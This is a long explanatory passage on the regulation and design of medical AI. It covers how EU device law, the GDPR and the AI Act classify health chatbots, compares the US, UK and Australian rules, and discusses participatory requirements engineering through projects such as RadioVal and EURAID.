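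How a chatbot produces answers greatly affects how hard it is to prove that it is safe, though it does not determine whether the chatbot is a medical device. If a chatbot is scripted, clinicians can check every line in advance. Marsfeldt and colleagues knew of no certified chatbot that was purely generative. They report that the first chatbot certified in Class IIb, Prof. Valmed, retrieves its answers from a controlled collection of documents, so a reviewer can trace each answer to its source.

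### Role: from assistant to clinical expert

Marsfeldt and colleagues define a chatbot's role by what it does, regardless of its name or tone. For example, a product called "AI doctor" is an educator if it only explains what diseases are. An occasional answer outside the stated role does not change the assessment, but a regulator may reconsider if such answers keep occurring. The table shows how the three laws apply to four roles.

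| Role | A typical question | Device law | Data protection law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | When is my next appointment? | Usually does not apply | Strict rules if it reads health records | Must tell users that it is an AI |
| Educator | What is aphasia (loss of language)? | Usually does not apply | Ordinary rules, unless users reveal health details | Must tell users that it is an AI |
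| Coach | How can I live more healthily? | Applies if the advice is meant to manage a disease | Strict rules if it uses health details | High-risk if it is a device in Class IIa or higher |
| Clinical expert | Can I drink wine while on my stroke medication? | Class IIa or higher | Strict rules | High-risk |

To answer the question about wine, the chatbot must apply knowledge about drug interactions to one person's treatment, which is clinical interpretation even if every fact comes from an approved database.

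Giving a health chatbot a modest role, such as educator, does less to limit a company's obligations under the GDPR than under device law. The GDPR sets stricter conditions for information about an identifiable person's health, and the company will usually need the user's explicit consent. Users can type anything, so even a chatbot meant only to educate may receive a message from someone who says they are 35 and have had a stroke. Even storing that message in a log counts as processing health data. Since the company could have foreseen this, Marsfeldt and colleagues recommend asking for consent before the first conversation.

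The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and mostly requires ordinary chatbots to disclose that they are AI. An AI system that is a medical device in Class IIa or higher is automatically high-risk. A chatbot that follows a fixed script does not count as AI, so the Act doesn't apply to it even if it is a medical device.

### Actionability: informing or recommending

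Two chatbots can use the same medical fact and have different legal obligations. One states that a drooping face and a weak arm may indicate a stroke. The other tells users who report these symptoms that they may be having a stroke and should seek emergency care. If the designers built the second chatbot to assess users' symptoms and direct them to care, it performs triage, which is a medical purpose, unlike general encouragement to see a doctor.

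A small difference in wording can affect whether a chatbot counts as a medical device. Suppose a patient asks whether they are right to take their anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots) in the morning. A chatbot that replies that the medical record lists noon is only retrieving information. One that replies "No, you are supposed to take that at noon" is correcting the patient's treatment, and may therefore be a device. The GDPR applies equally to both because both read the same record. Under the AI Act, the correction could move the chatbot from only having to disclose that it is AI to having to meet all the high-risk requirements.

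The patient will probably take the pill at noon either way, so the distinction depends more on what the manufacturer claims to do than on what happens to the patient. It may even favour a worse design. A chatbot that lists possible causes and recommends nothing has lighter obligations, but it leaves users to pick the right cause themselves. In the UK experiment with chatbots, people were barely better than chance at picking the right explanation from those a chatbot suggested.

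Software that supports decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa or higher even if a clinician reviews its output, so adding a clinician does not remove the obligations. A meaningful review can, however, help keep the software out of Classes IIb and III.

### Proactivity: who starts the conversation

Unprompted advice can be useful because people don't know what to ask. Few patients would think to ask whether to pack their medicine in more than one bag when they travel. Offering such tips does not make a chatbot a medical device, but Marsfeldt and colleagues argue that what triggers the advice can affect how regulators see the chatbot's purpose.

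The likelihood that a chatbot's advice counts as medical varies across six kinds of trigger. A tip of the day that everyone receives is unlikely to count. Seasonal advice, such as a warning about winter infections, is moderately likely to count because its timing might match a stage of treatment. Advice prompted by the topic of conversation, or by the answer to a follow-up question, falls between a daily tip and seasonal advice. The likelihood is high if the chatbot uses someone's diagnosis or predicts what they will need. These last two kinds of advice usually involve health data, so the stricter GDPR rules also apply.

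Some of these ratings are debatable. The example of a prediction is a message telling the user that they may be running low on a prescription and could request more. A pharmacy can work this out from the date and the number of pills, so it seems closer to administration than to medicine. The example of advice based on a diagnosis is a reminder to a user with high blood pressure to take anticoagulants, which do not treat high blood pressure. This mistake is a good reason to have someone check such messages.

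A chatbot that tries to change behaviour must also comply with the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Asking whether the user would like to do hand exercises now or later respects their choice. Marsfeldt and colleagues contrast such nudges with "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family", which exploits guilt. A single message like this would probably not be illegal, since the ban covers manipulation that materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that regularly frightened vulnerable patients might meet that standard, and a good medical purpose would not automatically excuse it.

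### EU law in December 2026

Marsfeldt and colleagues cite the original 2024 text of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended it, with effect from 27 July 2026. High-risk requirements for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI has applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

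The amendment did not change which medical devices count as high-risk. The AI Act has one list of product laws whose AI systems must meet its requirements directly (Section A of Annex I) and another whose systems are mostly exempt (Section B). The EU moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. MedTech Europe, an industry body, wanted manufacturers to deal with AI requirements through device law alone, and its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) describes the outcome as a defeat. A stroke chatbot in Class IIa is therefore still high-risk, as the analysis assumes, but the high-risk requirements don't apply yet.

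Another of the paper's judgements is doubtful under either version. When a patient asks when they can drive again, the answer depends partly on local law, and Marsfeldt and colleagues think such tailored legal advice would probably be high-risk. But the relevant entry in the AI Act covers systems for courts and similar bodies, not chatbots that answer patients' questions.

The original AI Act already included a grace period for high-risk systems that reach the market before its requirements start. The amendment clarifies how this works and moves the cut-off to the new dates. If a manufacturer lawfully sells even one unit of a system before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company might therefore launch early and then put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities, which may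 include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

More changes are likely. The European Commission has until August 2027 to specify where device law already provides equal protection, so that the matching AI Act requirements can be limited. It has also proposed a separate reform of device law. Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026) explains that this reform would move medical devices to the exempt list after all, leaving manufacturers with a few token obligations under the AI Act. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. If Parliament votes in favour,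 it must still agree a final text with the member states.

### The United States, Britain and Australia

A chatbot that recommends treatment to stroke survivors would generally be a medical device in the US and Australia too. These countries differ from the EU more clearly over tools for clinicians and over general-purpose chatbots.

American law exempts some clinical decision support software, which advises a clinician who keeps the final decision, from regulation as a medical device. Congress created the exemption in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation on 6 January 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists four criteria for the exemption. The first three are that the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. Covington's *5 Key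 Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the fourth, which is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software. Tools for patients and caregivers generally remain devices, according to the CITI Program, which runs courses on research and compliance.

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption. AI Consult, the tool that Penda Health tested in Kenya, reads written notes and gives a reason for each alert. It might qualify for the exemption in the US, but in the EU it would be at least Class IIa. The exemption's criterion about independent review is socio-technical, but it concerns whether the software makes review possible, and a busy clinician may not have time to read the reasons on the screen.

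Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA's commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation", and that the agency unusually did not ask for public comment first. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

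Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from the intended purpose. Great Britain did not adopt the EU's current regulation, and in 2025 its device classes still came from older EU directives, which put much advisory software in Class I. The MHRA planned to move some of this software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use.

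Australia has gone furthest on general-purpose AI. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) gives the example of a developer who discovers that consumers are using its general-information LLM for diagnoses and treatment plans. The developer must either stop the system from giving health advice or withdraw it until the TGA approves the new use. By contrast, Marsfeldt and colleagues say that systems such as ChatGPT typically fall outside EU device law, because their makers do not intend them for medical purposes and warn users not to rely on them for health advice.

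Allens' *Same rules, smarter tools* (2026) reports that the Australian position has prompted debate, but describes it as consistent with the principle that responsibility for a device continues after the sale. The Australian position is closer to socio-technical alignment than the European approach because it takes account of what people do with a product. But the duty begins when the manufacturer becomes aware of the medical use, which gives developers a reason not to look for such use. Blocking all health advice would also stop helpful answers.

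AI scribes, which summarise consultations for doctors, show the same gap between stated and actual use. Developers claim that scribes are not medical devices because they only summarise. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* quotes the TGA's reply that, according to users, scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options". The regulator now plans to review them, but not to rewrite the law. TGA's *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (2026) describes the existing framework as largely fit for purpose, with minor amendments possible.

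### What the rules require of a hospital

Device law places duties mostly on manufacturers. The AI Act also places them on deployers, so from August 2028 it will affect how a hospital organises work around a high-risk device.

The human oversight rules require the manufacturer to design the system so that people can understand its limits and override it, and the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly addresses the problem of warnings that go to a nurse who can't act on them. But the required authority is over the software, so the hospital meets that requirement if the nurse is free to ignore an alert, even if no doctor will come when the nurse believes it.

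The AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU weakened this duty, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. Such measures may achieve little, since some initial training was not enough to make Penda's clinicians act on red alerts.

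**Monitoring.** Manufacturers of high-risk systems must track how their products perform after sale, and hospitals must watch for problems and report serious ones. If the overnight software's predictions got worse after the hospital replaced its bedside monitors, these duties would give someone a reason to check. The Commission will publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2027, with an optional template for manufacturers.

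**Bias.** The amended Act lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This could help hospitals find bias like that seen in the cost-based care program. However, the provision expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

These laws leave much of what went wrong in earlier cases for the hospital alone to address. They do not specify whether the hospital should set an alert threshold to suit patients or exhausted staff, or whether clinicians should use the time a tool saves for longer appointments or for more of them. A device can also meet every legal requirement and go unused because staff have a more convenient alternative.

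The AI Act requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. This duty covers the Act's list of stand-alone uses, but not AI systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. If the EU moves devices to the exempt list, a hospital's duty to organise human oversight would no longer apply directly, and hospitals would keep such a duty only if the EU wrote a similar one into device law.

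### Do the classes push designers to remove useful functions?

Regulatory obligations grow with what a chatbot does, so a company can save time and money by making it do less. Improving a Class I product usually means updating its documentation, while a substantial change to a Class IIa product typically means another review and more clinical evidence. The TGA lists withholding the new feature as one of two lawful options when a scribe becomes able to suggest diagnoses. Marsfeldt and colleagues show that this incentive exists, but not how often designers act on it.

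The most troubling example concerns suicide, for which stroke survivors are at increased risk. Some recovery questionnaires ask patients whether they have thought about harming themselves. The designer has four options:

- Leave the question out. For a group at increased risk, this could be negligent.
- Show the number of a helpline. This generally does not make the chatbot a medical device.
- Alert a clinician automatically. The chatbot then probably belongs in Class IIb, even if it was only collecting data for research.
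- Counsel the patient. This could put it in Class III.

The cheapest option that is likely to be lawful is therefore to give a phone number to someone who has just reported suicidal thoughts. An alert is not clearly better for every patient, since it takes away the choice to seek help and may lead people who know about it to hide what they feel. But the cost of certification gives the designer a reason to avoid alerts regardless of what is best for patients.

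Even in this case, it is reasonable to ask for outside review before anyone depends on the system. Once a hospital has automatic alerts, its staff may stop reading the questionnaires themselves, and a patient could then die if an alert silently fails. Marsfeldt and colleagues argue more generally that limiting a chatbot may be necessary to make it safe enough to deploy, and that simple tools can do a lot of good without being medical devices. A phone alarm, for instance, can remind people to take their medicine. The UK experiment supports their argument, because chatbots that seemed helpful did not improve people's decisions. A manufacturer might never discover this if it were not required to provide evidence.

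The reply is weaker when people have an alternative, because removing the function from the regulated product then doesn't remove the risk. A patient whose hospital chatbot won't discuss drinking wine while on medication can ask a general-purpose chatbot, which has no certification and may not know what the patient is taking.

Marsfeldt and colleagues suggest two ways to keep ambitious functions. A company can launch a simple Class I version and add riskier functions later. This brings in money and feedback early, but the feedback cannot show whether the missing functions would be safe. Or the company can put the medical functions in a separate certified module, which an ordinary wellbeing chatbot calls when needed. Regulators may reject the separation if the parts are tightly integrated or the company markets them as one product. Patients also do not sort their questions into medical and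 non-medical ones, so the uncertified chatbot would have to send a remark about a glass of wine to the medical module, and a patient could come to harm if it didn't.

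## Design studies: turning stakeholder needs into system requirements

The law determines what the maker of a medical chatbot has to prove, but it doesn't specify most of what the chatbot should do. Designers have to learn that from the chatbot's users and the people it affects. Interviews can reveal what these people want, but often not precisely enough for a programmer to build it. Requirements engineering turns these needs into requirements, which are statements precise enough to test, and tracks each one until the product meets it.

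*Integrating Participatory Social Innovation Into Requirements Engineering for AI Health Care Solutions* (Dantas, Cabrita and colleagues, 2026) describes how RadioVal, a European project with 16 partner institutions from 13 countries, turned stakeholder needs into system requirements. RadioVal is testing AI that uses MRI scans to predict how well a breast cancer will respond to chemotherapy given before surgery.

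### From 148 participants to 184 requirements

The project first identified seven groups with a stake in the tool, then recruited 148 participants from them: 53 health professionals, 40 patients and carers, 26 AI developers, 17 ethicists and regulators, seven hospital administrators, four policymakers and one person from an organisation that pays for care.

The researchers then collected these people's needs by surveying 23 clinicians, holding two focus groups with 16 patients and carers, interviewing six people at length, and running three rounds of workshops with the other 103. The first round was an informal discussion, the second produced ideas, and the third examined a prototype. The researchers also searched for demands on the tool in the relevant laws and in the grant agreement, which states what the project promised the European Commission in return for its money.

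A requirements engineer turned this material into 218 draft requirements, each with a number, a source, a reason, an author and a revision history. Anyone who thought the engineer had misunderstood what the clinicians said in a workshop could look up the source and object. The engineers and the project's clinical and technical leads then merged duplicates and rejected drafts that were infeasible or outside the project's scope, which left 184.

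Five experts from the project ranked the requirements using the MoSCoW method. Each expert labelled each requirement "must have" (2 points), "should have" (1), "could have" (0) or "will not have" (−1). Requirements with an average of at least 1.5 became "must have", and those with an average from 0.5 to 1.4 became "should have".

| Source | Drafted | Accepted | Must or should have | Could have | Will not have |
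|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant agreement | 44 | 44 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Stakeholders | 158 | 125 | 77 | 33 | 15 |
| Law | 16 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The 184 requirements therefore include 15 things the project decided not to do. Everything promised to the funder became a "must" or a "should", but only about half of what came from stakeholders did. Merged duplicates may explain some of the difference, and a project has to honour its contract. But patients who join after the contract is signed can influence only what it leaves open. For example, young cancer patients in Poland wanted information about their further care and about clinical trials they might join. Dantas and colleagues call this clearly valuable, but the project had no resources for it, so it became a "will not have".

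Next, the technical partners wrote 80 solution requirements, which describe what the software must do, and linked them to the original list so the team could check whether it had forgotten anything. Many of the original requirements had no matching software feature, partly because the project also produces policy recommendations and other documents. For these requirements, the team periodically recorded who was responsible and whether the work was at risk, in progress or finished.

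The paper's most detailed example is *medigan*, a software library of models that generate artificial medical images for training other AI. Its users, who are AI developers, wanted something they could import into Python programs, and they got it. But the paper gives no comparable account of a patient's request that became a finished feature.

The last step is to revise the list. The published version dates from August 2024, and the team keeps its tracking sheet open for changes. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not by itself deal with changes in patients or equipment after deployment. Other guidance has a similar gap. In *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, Evans, Bryant and colleagues reviewed 32 frameworks for developing or evaluating software that advises clinicians. Nine made no recommendations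 about involving clinicians, and none suggested involving them in monitoring a tool after its release, although they are well placed to notice when its advice stops making sense.

### Can anyone test these requirements?

One requirement in the grant agreement is that the tool "shall be tested with at least 2700 cases". This is easy to check by counting, but the project could meet it even if every prediction were wrong, because it sets no minimum score.

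Another requirement is that prediction bias "should be prevented between individual patients of different races". Nobody can test this as written, because it does not define bias or set a limit on it, and because this kind of bias shows up in comparisons between groups, not individuals. A testable version might require that, among patients who respond to chemotherapy, the share the tool correctly identifies differ by no more than five percentage points between racial groups, with at least 200 such patients in each group. Writing it this way exposes a gap in the available training data, which lack information on race.

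Health professionals also "want to receive training (inc material, time)" on using the tool. The project could test this by checking whether 90% of users had completed a two-hour course during working hours. But attendance is only a proxy for competence, and training may do little to change behaviour, as happened at Penda Health. Dantas and colleagues suggest linking this requirement to measures such as mental workload and efficiency, which would be a better test.

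Stakeholder requirements can arguably express wishes, with precision coming later in the solution requirements. One of the paper's examples of a solution requirement is a system that handles 100 login attempts a minute and answers each correct one within half a second. The risk is that only the technical requirements ever become this precise. If the team never sets a numerical target for "prevent racial bias", it can report progress for years without knowing whether the tool is biased.

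Dantas and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether the requirements capture what people need. A tool can pass verification but fail validation. For example, an American care program predicted patients' costs well, but patients needed it to predict illness.

### The values hierarchy

A number like five percentage points doesn't follow from the idea of fairness, so someone has to choose it, and others may want to know why. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes the values hierarchy, a tool for making such choices visible. The top level is a value, such as privacy. The middle level consists of norms, which define what respecting that value means in a particular setting. The bottom level consists of design requirements, which specify what engineers should build.

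Van de Poel's example is a health app that has to protect privacy. People understand privacy in at least three ways, and each leads to a different app.

| What privacy means | Norm for the app | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others should know as little as possible about the user | Collect the minimum of data and delete it after a set time |
| Control | Users decide who sees what | Record each user's choices and let them change their minds |
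| Fit with the setting | Data go only where people would expect | Allow sharing with the user's doctor but not with an employer |

Designers can also work upwards from a requirement by asking what it is for. Suppose the overnight warning software sends an alert only when the risk exceeds 20%. Asking why might reveal that someone wanted to spare the nurses false alarms. The patients could then point out that nobody had considered how they feel about missed cases.

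*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) stresses that the steps down the hierarchy are not logical deductions. Two careful teams can start from the same value and write different requirements. The hierarchy therefore can't prove that a requirement is right, but it shows where people made choices that others can dispute.

Values also conflict. Van de Poel describes four ways to deal with this:

- **Optimising** puts both values on one scale, such as money, and picks the design with the best total.
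- **Satisficing** sets a minimum for each value and accepts any design that meets them all.
- **Respecification** looks for another reasonable interpretation of a value that removes the conflict.
- **Innovation** looks for a new design that avoids the conflict.

The barrier across the Oosterschelde, a Dutch sea inlet, is an example of innovation. According to Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, the original plan was to close off the inlet with a dam, which would have protected the land from floods but destroyed the saltwater ecosystem. Fishermen and environmental groups objected, and engineers instead built a barrier that closes only in severe weather.

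### An invented example: discharge medication advice

In this invented example, a hospital in the EU wants an LLM to draft the sheet that tells patients which medicines to take at home. The tool would probably be a medical device in Class IIa or higher, so the AI Act's rules on human oversight would apply to it from August 2028. The table traces one demand from the law and one from ward practice.

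| | From the law | From the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The AI Act requires oversight by competent people who can override the tool | Nurses say that patients' transport leaves at noon, whether or not their sheets are ready |
| Value | Safety | Continuity of care |
| Norm | No patient should rely on advice that nobody competent has checked | Every patient should leave knowing what to take |
| Requirement | R1: The tool releases no sheet until a pharmacist has signed it | R2: At least 95% of patients have their sheet by noon |
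| Feature | Printing stays locked until the pharmacist signs, and the screen highlights every changed drug | The tool drafts the sheet as soon as the doctor finalises the prescription |
| Test | None of 200 unsigned drafts can be printed, and pharmacists correct at least 38 of 40 errors planted in drafts | Staff count the sheets ready by noon on two wards for four weeks |
| Responsible person | Chief pharmacist | Ward manager |
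| Trigger for review | An unsigned sheet reaches a patient, or the law changes | The rate falls below 90% in any week, or the transport times change |

The hospital chose to meet the AI Act by requiring a pharmacist's signature. The Act does not mention pharmacists or signatures, so the hospital has to be able to defend that choice. R1 needs both of its tests. The first shows that nobody can skip the signature, but only the planted errors would reveal that a hurried pharmacist had signed without reading.

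The requirements conflict. On a typical morning, 24 patients are due to leave, and the doctors finalise their prescriptions at ten o'clock. One pharmacist takes eight minutes to check a sheet, so can check 15 by noon. That is 63% of the patients, far below the 95% in R2, and the other nine would go home without a sheet.

The chief pharmacist, the ward manager, a doctor and a patient representative meet to settle the conflict, with one vote each. They rule out weighing lateness against safety on a single scale, because the hospital can't trade away a legal duty. They could satisfice by lowering the target in R2 to 60%, but the patient representative objects that nine people a day would still leave without advice. They could also innovate by checking the sheets the afternoon before, but the pharmacist has no free time then.

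Respecification works better. The law requires a competent person, who need not be a pharmacist. Ten of the 24 patients take high-risk drugs, such as insulin or anticoagulants, and the pharmacist can check their sheets in 80 minutes. Two ward doctors split the other 14, which takes each doctor 28 minutes at four minutes per patient. All the sheets are ready before noon. The chief pharmacist votes against this plan because doctors tend to overlook their own mistakes. The others amend it so that no doctor checks their own prescriptions, but the chief pharmacist still disagrees.

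The hospital records the following:

- **Conflict:** R1 prevents the ward from meeting R2. Nine of 24 patients would leave without a sheet.
- **Rejected options:** a lower target, and checking the day before, with the reasons for rejecting each.
- **Decision:** R1 now requires a pharmacist's signature for high-risk drugs, and otherwise the signature of a doctor who did not write the prescription.
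- **Dissent:** the chief pharmacist expects doctors to miss more errors than pharmacists would.
- **Cost:** 28 minutes each morning for two doctors.
- **Review:** after three months, or at once if doctors correct fewer than 38 of 40 planted errors.

Recording the chief pharmacist's dissent lets the hospital test whether the worry is justified. Recording the time required and the reason for it also protects the arrangement, because a new manager who wanted to free up the doctors' mornings would otherwise have no way of knowing that R1 depends on those 28 minutes.

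Engineers have standardised parts of this process. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000TM* (2022) explains a standard in which a numbered chain, kept in a "Value Register", links each value to the system requirements that serve it. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) write social, legal and ethical requirements in a form that software can check for conflicts, and demonstrate the method on a network of medical body sensors. Such software could flag a conflict between a rule that a sheet must be released by noon and a rule that it must not be released unsigned, but it would need the staffing figures to calculate that the rules clash for nine patients a day.

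### A checklist for development teams

RadioVal's process took about two years, and many hospitals will want something quicker. *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings* (Owoyemi, 2025) has 35 questions on planning, design and development, and preparation for use. A team answers each with "yes", "no" or "partially done".

The questions come from 20 earlier publications, a study of a sepsis alert system, and a Delphi study, in which experts rate proposals anonymously over several rounds. Owoyemi recruited 65 professionals for the Delphi study, including doctors, nurses and AI researchers. In the first round, 35 of them rated 45 questions for relevance. After their comments, Owoyemi cut the list to 34 questions. The panel approved these in a second round, and Owoyemi then added one more.

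Some of the questions could have helped with earlier failures. One is whether the tool fits the organisation's governance and regulatory frameworks. Asking this early enough might have alerted the hospital that bought ChatAI to the limits on uploads. But the checklist puts this question in its last stage, when much of the design is already fixed.

A checklist is useful as a reminder, but it can't show how well a team has done something. Another question on the list is "Have you accounted for and evaluated existing clinical workflows?" The designers of the discharge tool could honestly answer yes after one visit to the ward, without learning that transport leaves at noon. One panel member suggested asking whether a policy document is complete instead of whether the team has considered policies, which would make the answers easier to check. Others found the list too long. Owoyemi replies that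 the questions are deliberately general so that people can use them quickly, and calls the list a minimum guideline.

### Radiology software that users can adjust

Sometimes people's needs differ so much that no single requirement suits everyone. Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues found this when they designed AI support for reading chest X-rays (*It depends*, 2024). They worked with 13 radiologists at seven sites in Denmark and Kenya, over 19 sessions and three prototype versions. From the second version onwards, the radiologists tried the prototype on real, anonymised X-rays.

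The radiologists' needs varied with the type of clinic, their experience, the patient and the day of the week. One at a busy hospital wanted the software to put urgent cases first, but said this would be little use to someone with only five X-rays to read. At an imaging clinic in Denmark, the main worry was overlooking a small tumour that nobody else would look for until the patient came back. Senior radiologists did not want help with obvious findings, but some junior ones welcomed the extra information.

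Zając and colleagues recommend letting users change what the software does, which findings it looks for, the confidence threshold for reporting one, and how it marks the finding on the image. A radiologist could accept more false alarms for a collapsed lung, which may need immediate treatment, than for long-standing scarring. One radiologist suggested a lower threshold on Fridays, so that no critical case would wait unread over the weekend.

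This approach resolves many disagreements between radiologists, but whoever controls the settings must still weigh patients' interests against those of staff. A senior radiologist in Kenya expected managers at private hospitals, who fear lawsuits, to want the software to "catch it all", which would irritate some radiologists. If each radiologist chooses a threshold, a patient's chance of an alert depends on who is on duty, and the sessions included no patients who could comment on this.

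Users may also not understand the effects of the settings they choose. The last prototype estimated how many false alarms each threshold would cause, but radiologists still found the effect hard to imagine, and one called the setting "a bit arbitrary". A sensible compromise would be for the hospital to set limits with patients' help, let radiologists adjust the threshold within those limits, and record every change. The study shows what radiologists want to adjust, but it did not measure diagnostic accuracy or patients' health, so it cannot show whether those adjustments help.

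### EURAID: one person in charge

*Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* (2026) proposes EURAID, a framework for hospitals that build their own AI devices. EU law lets hospitals do this without the usual certification if they meet safety and quality standards, do not produce them on an industrial scale, and cannot meet their patients' needs with an equivalent product on the market.

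The framework has six steps: involve stakeholders, agree on the goal and intended purpose, develop the system, test it, train the staff, and deploy, monitor and eventually retire the system. Its most useful idea is the AI-System Owner, one person who is accountable for the system's performance and safety throughout. In the invented example, the chief pharmacist and the ward manager are each responsible for one requirement, and an AI-System Owner would be responsible for noticing that the two conflict.

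EURAID was developed through four expert workshops, each with five to 25 participants. Patients had little direct involvement. The organisers treated the experts as potential patients too, and asked two international patient organisations for comments.

Three tools from a German research project illustrate the EURAID framework. Managers, developers, IT staff, clinical experts and users helped develop one that drafts discharge letters. The published list of those involved does not include employee representatives or quality managers, although both are key stakeholders in EURAID. The list for a second tool, a voice assistant for patients in bed, has no AI-System Owner. The project was separate from EURAID and stops before clinical testing, so these examples do not show whether following all six steps would produce a better tool.

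### Taking part without power to decide

Critics of participatory design say it often collects people's opinions but leaves the decisions unchanged. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks forms of participation by how much power they give people. Surveys and one-off consultations are in the middle, where people can speak but nobody has to act on what they say. *ONION* (2025) relays a warning about "participation washing", in which an organisation involves people superficially to satisfy the law or improve its image.

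The criticism partly applies to RadioVal. Patients and carers made up more than a quarter of the participants, but none of them ranked the requirements. Dantas and colleagues explain that the technical wording would have made it hard for patients to take part, so an expert who had worked with them earlier helped to represent their views. This is a weak reason for excluding patients from the whole ranking, because they had asked for information about clinical trials and could have judged how much it mattered. Dantas and colleagues accept that a stand-in can't fully replace patients, and recommend involving them more directly in future.

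People can still have influence without a vote. After the stakeholder workshops, the RadioVal team significantly revised the content or priority of 116 requirements. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* cites a project on severe mental illness that shifted its focus to explainable AI because of advice from patients and members of the public. To distinguish such cases from empty consultation, *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that counts participation only if someone has documented it and can link it to a change in the system or its governance. RadioVal's revision history already provides part of such a record.

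The EURAID proposal argues instead that not every group should have an equal say in every decision. Pretending otherwise would slow the work and leave people disillusioned, so organisers should tell each group how much influence it will have. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* sets a good example by reporting that its public advisers improved the wording of the materials but had no authority over the design of the trial.

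Van de Poel adds that stakeholders may want things that are wrong, such as to discriminate. This is a reason to examine everyone's demands, including the experts'. Patients should have a vote when a project decides which of their needs to drop, though they do not need one on how a database stores passwords.

### Consensus that hides conflict

Averaging experts' ratings can hide disagreement. Three of RadioVal's five experts rated the requirement on racial bias a "must have", and two rated it only a "could have" because the data were lacking. The average is (2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 1.2, which by the project's rule means "should have", a rating none of them gave. One "must have" and four "should have" ratings would also average 1.2, but those experts would be close to agreement.

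Dantas and colleagues also publish a disagreement score, which is the smallest number of steps needed to bring all five experts to the same rating. The requirement on racial bias scored 4, the highest of all, because two experts would each have to move two steps. The second case would score only 1. The experts agreed completely on 76 of the 184 requirements. But all five worked on the project, so the score can't detect a conflict between the project and its patients. The patient focus groups, one of younger and one of older adults, had noticeably different needs.

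The wording of a question can also hide conflict. In the final round of the Delphi study, the panel agreed that all 34 questions were relevant. One is whether the team has identified the key stakeholders. People can easily agree that this question is relevant and still disagree about who those stakeholders are.

Van de Poel warns that negotiated compromises may reflect the views of the most powerful and neglect less visible people. But stakeholders can genuinely agree on a requirement for different reasons. A nurse may want the medication sheet by noon to avoid phone calls from worried patients, while a patient may want it by then to avoid a dangerous mistake. This kind of agreement is enough to build a tool, provided the record shows who disagreed and why.

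### Do patients end up healthier?

There is little evidence that participatory design improves health. In *Co-designing care for multimorbidity*, Sumner, Ng and colleagues (2024) looked for health services that patients and professionals had designed together for people with several long-term conditions. Few of these services involved AI. Only two of the 13 reports they found measured health or wellbeing, one in a randomised trial with 134 people and the other in a controlled study of 1,933. Of the 17 outcomes in the two studies, four favoured the co-designed service.

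*Digital Interventions Targeting Parents to Improve Early Childhood Movement* allows a rough comparison between digital programmes developed with some user involvement and those that reported none. Of the 24 programmes that involved users, 16 (67%) showed some evidence of working, as did 10 of the 14 (71%) that reported no involvement. The difference is too small to mean anything, and "involvement" ranged from asking parents which delivery platform they preferred to intensive work with many groups. Better evidence is hard to find, and *An umbrella review on how digital health intervention co-design is conducted* rates all 21 reviews it covers as critically low in quality.

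Involving stakeholders also takes time and can go wrong. *Optimizing Participant Engagement in Cyberhealth Co-Design* cites reviews that found misunderstandings between users and developers, open conflicts, and expectations that the product could not meet.

Sumner and colleagues found that the process had other benefits, making services more relevant, usable and acceptable. This matters because a tool can only help if people use it. However, acceptability is a poor substitute for health outcomes, because people may like a tool that does not help them, as in the UK chatbot experiment.

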